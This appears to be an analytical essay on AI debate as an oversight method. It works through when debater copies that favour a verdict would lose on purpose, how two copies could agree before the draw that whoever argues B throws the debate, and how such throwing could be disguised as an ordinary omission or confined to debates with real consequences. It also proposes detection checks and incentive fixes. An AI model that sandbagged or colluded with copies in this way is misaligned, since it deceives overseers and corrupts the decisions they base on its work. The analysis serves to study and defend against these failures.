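An advocate that believes its side is wrong may still try to win, but one that wants the other side to win has a reason not to. Suppose two copies of the adviser debate whether a drug will pass, and both want the judge to decide that it will. The copy that has to argue that the drug won't pass can get the verdict it wants by arguing badly.

Suppose the drug will in fact fail, and that the judge would see this in 80% of honest debates. The judge's chance of wrongly choosing A then depends on who wants it:

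| Debaters that want A enough to lose for it | Chance of verdict A |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| One of the two | 60% |
| Both | 100% |

If only one debater favors A, the coin flip gives some protection. Half the time that debater draws A and has to beat an opponent that is trying to win, and half the time it draws B and loses on purpose. If both favor A, the coin flip only determines which of them loses on purpose.

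Developers can try to prevent this by making victory worth more. Let G be the difference in reward between winning and losing, and let V be how much a debater values verdict A over verdict B, measured in the same points. A debater arguing for B wins with probability w if it tries and with a lower probability t if it holds back. Trying raises its expected reward by (w − t)·G, but it also makes A less likely, which costs (w − t)·V. The net benefit of trying is therefore

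(w − t)·(G − V)

So the debater tries to win only if G is greater than V. Its debating skill affects the size of the benefit but not its sign.

With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, G is 2. If the debater would win 80% of the time by trying and never by holding back, its expected totals, including what it gets from verdict A, are:

| Value of verdict A | Trying to win | Losing on purpose |
|---|---|---|
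| 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

A debater that cares about the drug itself values the verdict for its consequences. If verdict A would attract enough patients to raise the chance of a pass by 0.2, and the debater values a pass at 10 points, then V is 2 and the debater has no reason to prefer winning. A more influential verdict requires a larger reward for winning.

Setting G just above V prevents deliberate losing but still leaves an uneven contest. The copy arguing for A gains G + V by winning, while the copy arguing for B gains only G − V. In a standard model of contests, effort costs points and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Two otherwise equal debaters then work in proportion to what they stand to gain, so A wins with probability

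(G + V)/2G = 1/2 + V/2G

If V is 0.5 and G is 2, A wins 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. To keep A's advantage to one percentage point, G would have to be 50 times V.

But developers can't simply choose G, because the debater's behavior depends on the weight that training has led it to put on winning. Many training methods rescale rewards to a standard size, so multiplying every reward by 50 may change nothing.

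Training discourages deliberate losing to some extent, because a copy that deliberately loses a debate gets a low reward, which makes whatever it did less likely. But this works only if the copy sometimes tries to win. If it gives up in every debate about a certain kind of drug, it never produces a winning speech for training to reinforce. Training would also never penalize a copy that tries during training and gives up only when a verdict has real consequences.

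### A pact that costs nothing

The condition that G must exceed V assumes that each copy decides for itself after seeing the draw. Two copies that both want A to win would do better to agree before the draw that whichever gets B will lose on purpose.

In the same example, suppose each copy values verdict A at 0.5 points. Each expects a reward of zero whether they debate honestly or agree to let A win, because each is equally likely to be assigned the winning side. If they debate honestly, the judge picks A only 20% of the time, which is worth 0.1 to each copy. If they agree to let A win, that verdict is certain and worth 0.5, so each gains 0.4. A pact like this is attractive to both copies however little they care about A, because it doesn't reduce their combined reward.

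The coin flip makes the pact fair because both copies are equally likely to have to argue for B. If one copy always had to do it, that copy would bear the whole burden and might refuse.

The pact can break after the draw. The copy that gets B would now expect 0.7 from trying and −0.5 from keeping its word, so it will break the pact if it thinks only about what its own choice will cause. But it might reason that an identical copy in its position would make the same choice, so if it breaks the pact, such pacts would always fail. Copies that reason this way can cooperate without communicating. The copies might also cooperate simply because training gave both the same habit of conceding when an argument for B seems wrong to them.

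### How likely is it?

Language models can underperform deliberately. In safety tests, some have given wrong answers on purpose after reading that a high score would lead developers to restrict them, and researchers have trained others to hide a skill until the prompt contains a password. But most of these experiments gave the model a reason to underperform, so they are weak evidence of how often a debater would deliberately lose without prompting.

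In a milder case, safety training made a Llama model refuse to play the attacker. A debater trained to be cautious about medicine might similarly do badly when it has to argue that a risky drug is safe.

There is less evidence about collusion between copies. Carro and colleagues cite findings that language models acting as judges favor their own writing, but copies share this bias without any agreement between them. Still, debaters that want the same verdict have more to gain from colluding than forecasters that care only about their scores.

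A thrown debate may be hard to recognize, because the debater can make a competent case and leave out the one fact that would have settled the matter. Honest human experts overlooked useful evidence in debates about short stories, so a deliberate omission would look like an ordinary mistake.

### Comparing win rates on both sides

One proposed check is to have a model argue both sides of the same question many times and compare how often it wins. The choice of opponent matters a great deal. Suppose again that drug A's supporters should win 20% of honest debates between equally good debaters:

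| Debater | Opponent | Wins arguing for A | Wins arguing for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no preference | A different, neutral model | 20% | 80% |
| Loses on purpose for B | A different, neutral model | 20% | 0% |
| Loses on purpose for B | Its own copy | 100% | 0% |

When a model debates its own copy, its win rates on the two sides always add up to 100%, because one copy wins whenever the other loses. Developers would see the same numbers as in the last row if A were obviously true and both copies were doing their best. They therefore can't tell from debates between copies whether one copy lost on purpose or the question was easy.

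The two rates should add up to about 100% against a different model of equal ability if both models are trying, whichever answer is true. In the second row they add up to only 20%. But a weak debater's rates can also have a low total. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash won 20% of its debates with o3 across both sides, so its two rates added up to 40%, and nobody suspects it of losing on purpose. The warning sign is a total that is much lower on questions where the model might have a stake than on other questions of similar difficulty.

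Developers would also have to balance the speaking order. When models took turns, the second speaker won more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings that Carro and colleagues tested. If the model holds back only a little, developers also need many debates to detect it: about 300 of each kind for an 80% chance of noticing, by the usual statistical standard, that a win rate has dropped from 80% to 70%.

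The neutral opponent is the hardest part to supply. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share a preference and could then fail the same debates. Questions with known answers help here. If a model can answer a question correctly when asked directly but loses to a weaker opponent when arguing for that answer, it is either a poor advocate or an unwilling one. Developers can then give the same side to another model and see whether it finds a winning argument that the first one left out.

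Developers could also make each verdict matter less to the debaters. Suppose people act on only a share q of the verdicts, chosen at random after the debate. A debater arguing for B then risks its full reward by losing on purpose, but affects a real decision only some of the time, so it tries to win if G is greater than q·V. If people use one verdict in a hundred, a reward gap of 2 is enough to make a debater try to win if it values verdict A at less than 200 points. However, 99 debates then go unused for every one that informs a decision, and a debater that can tell which drugs are real could choose to lose only the debates about those drugs.
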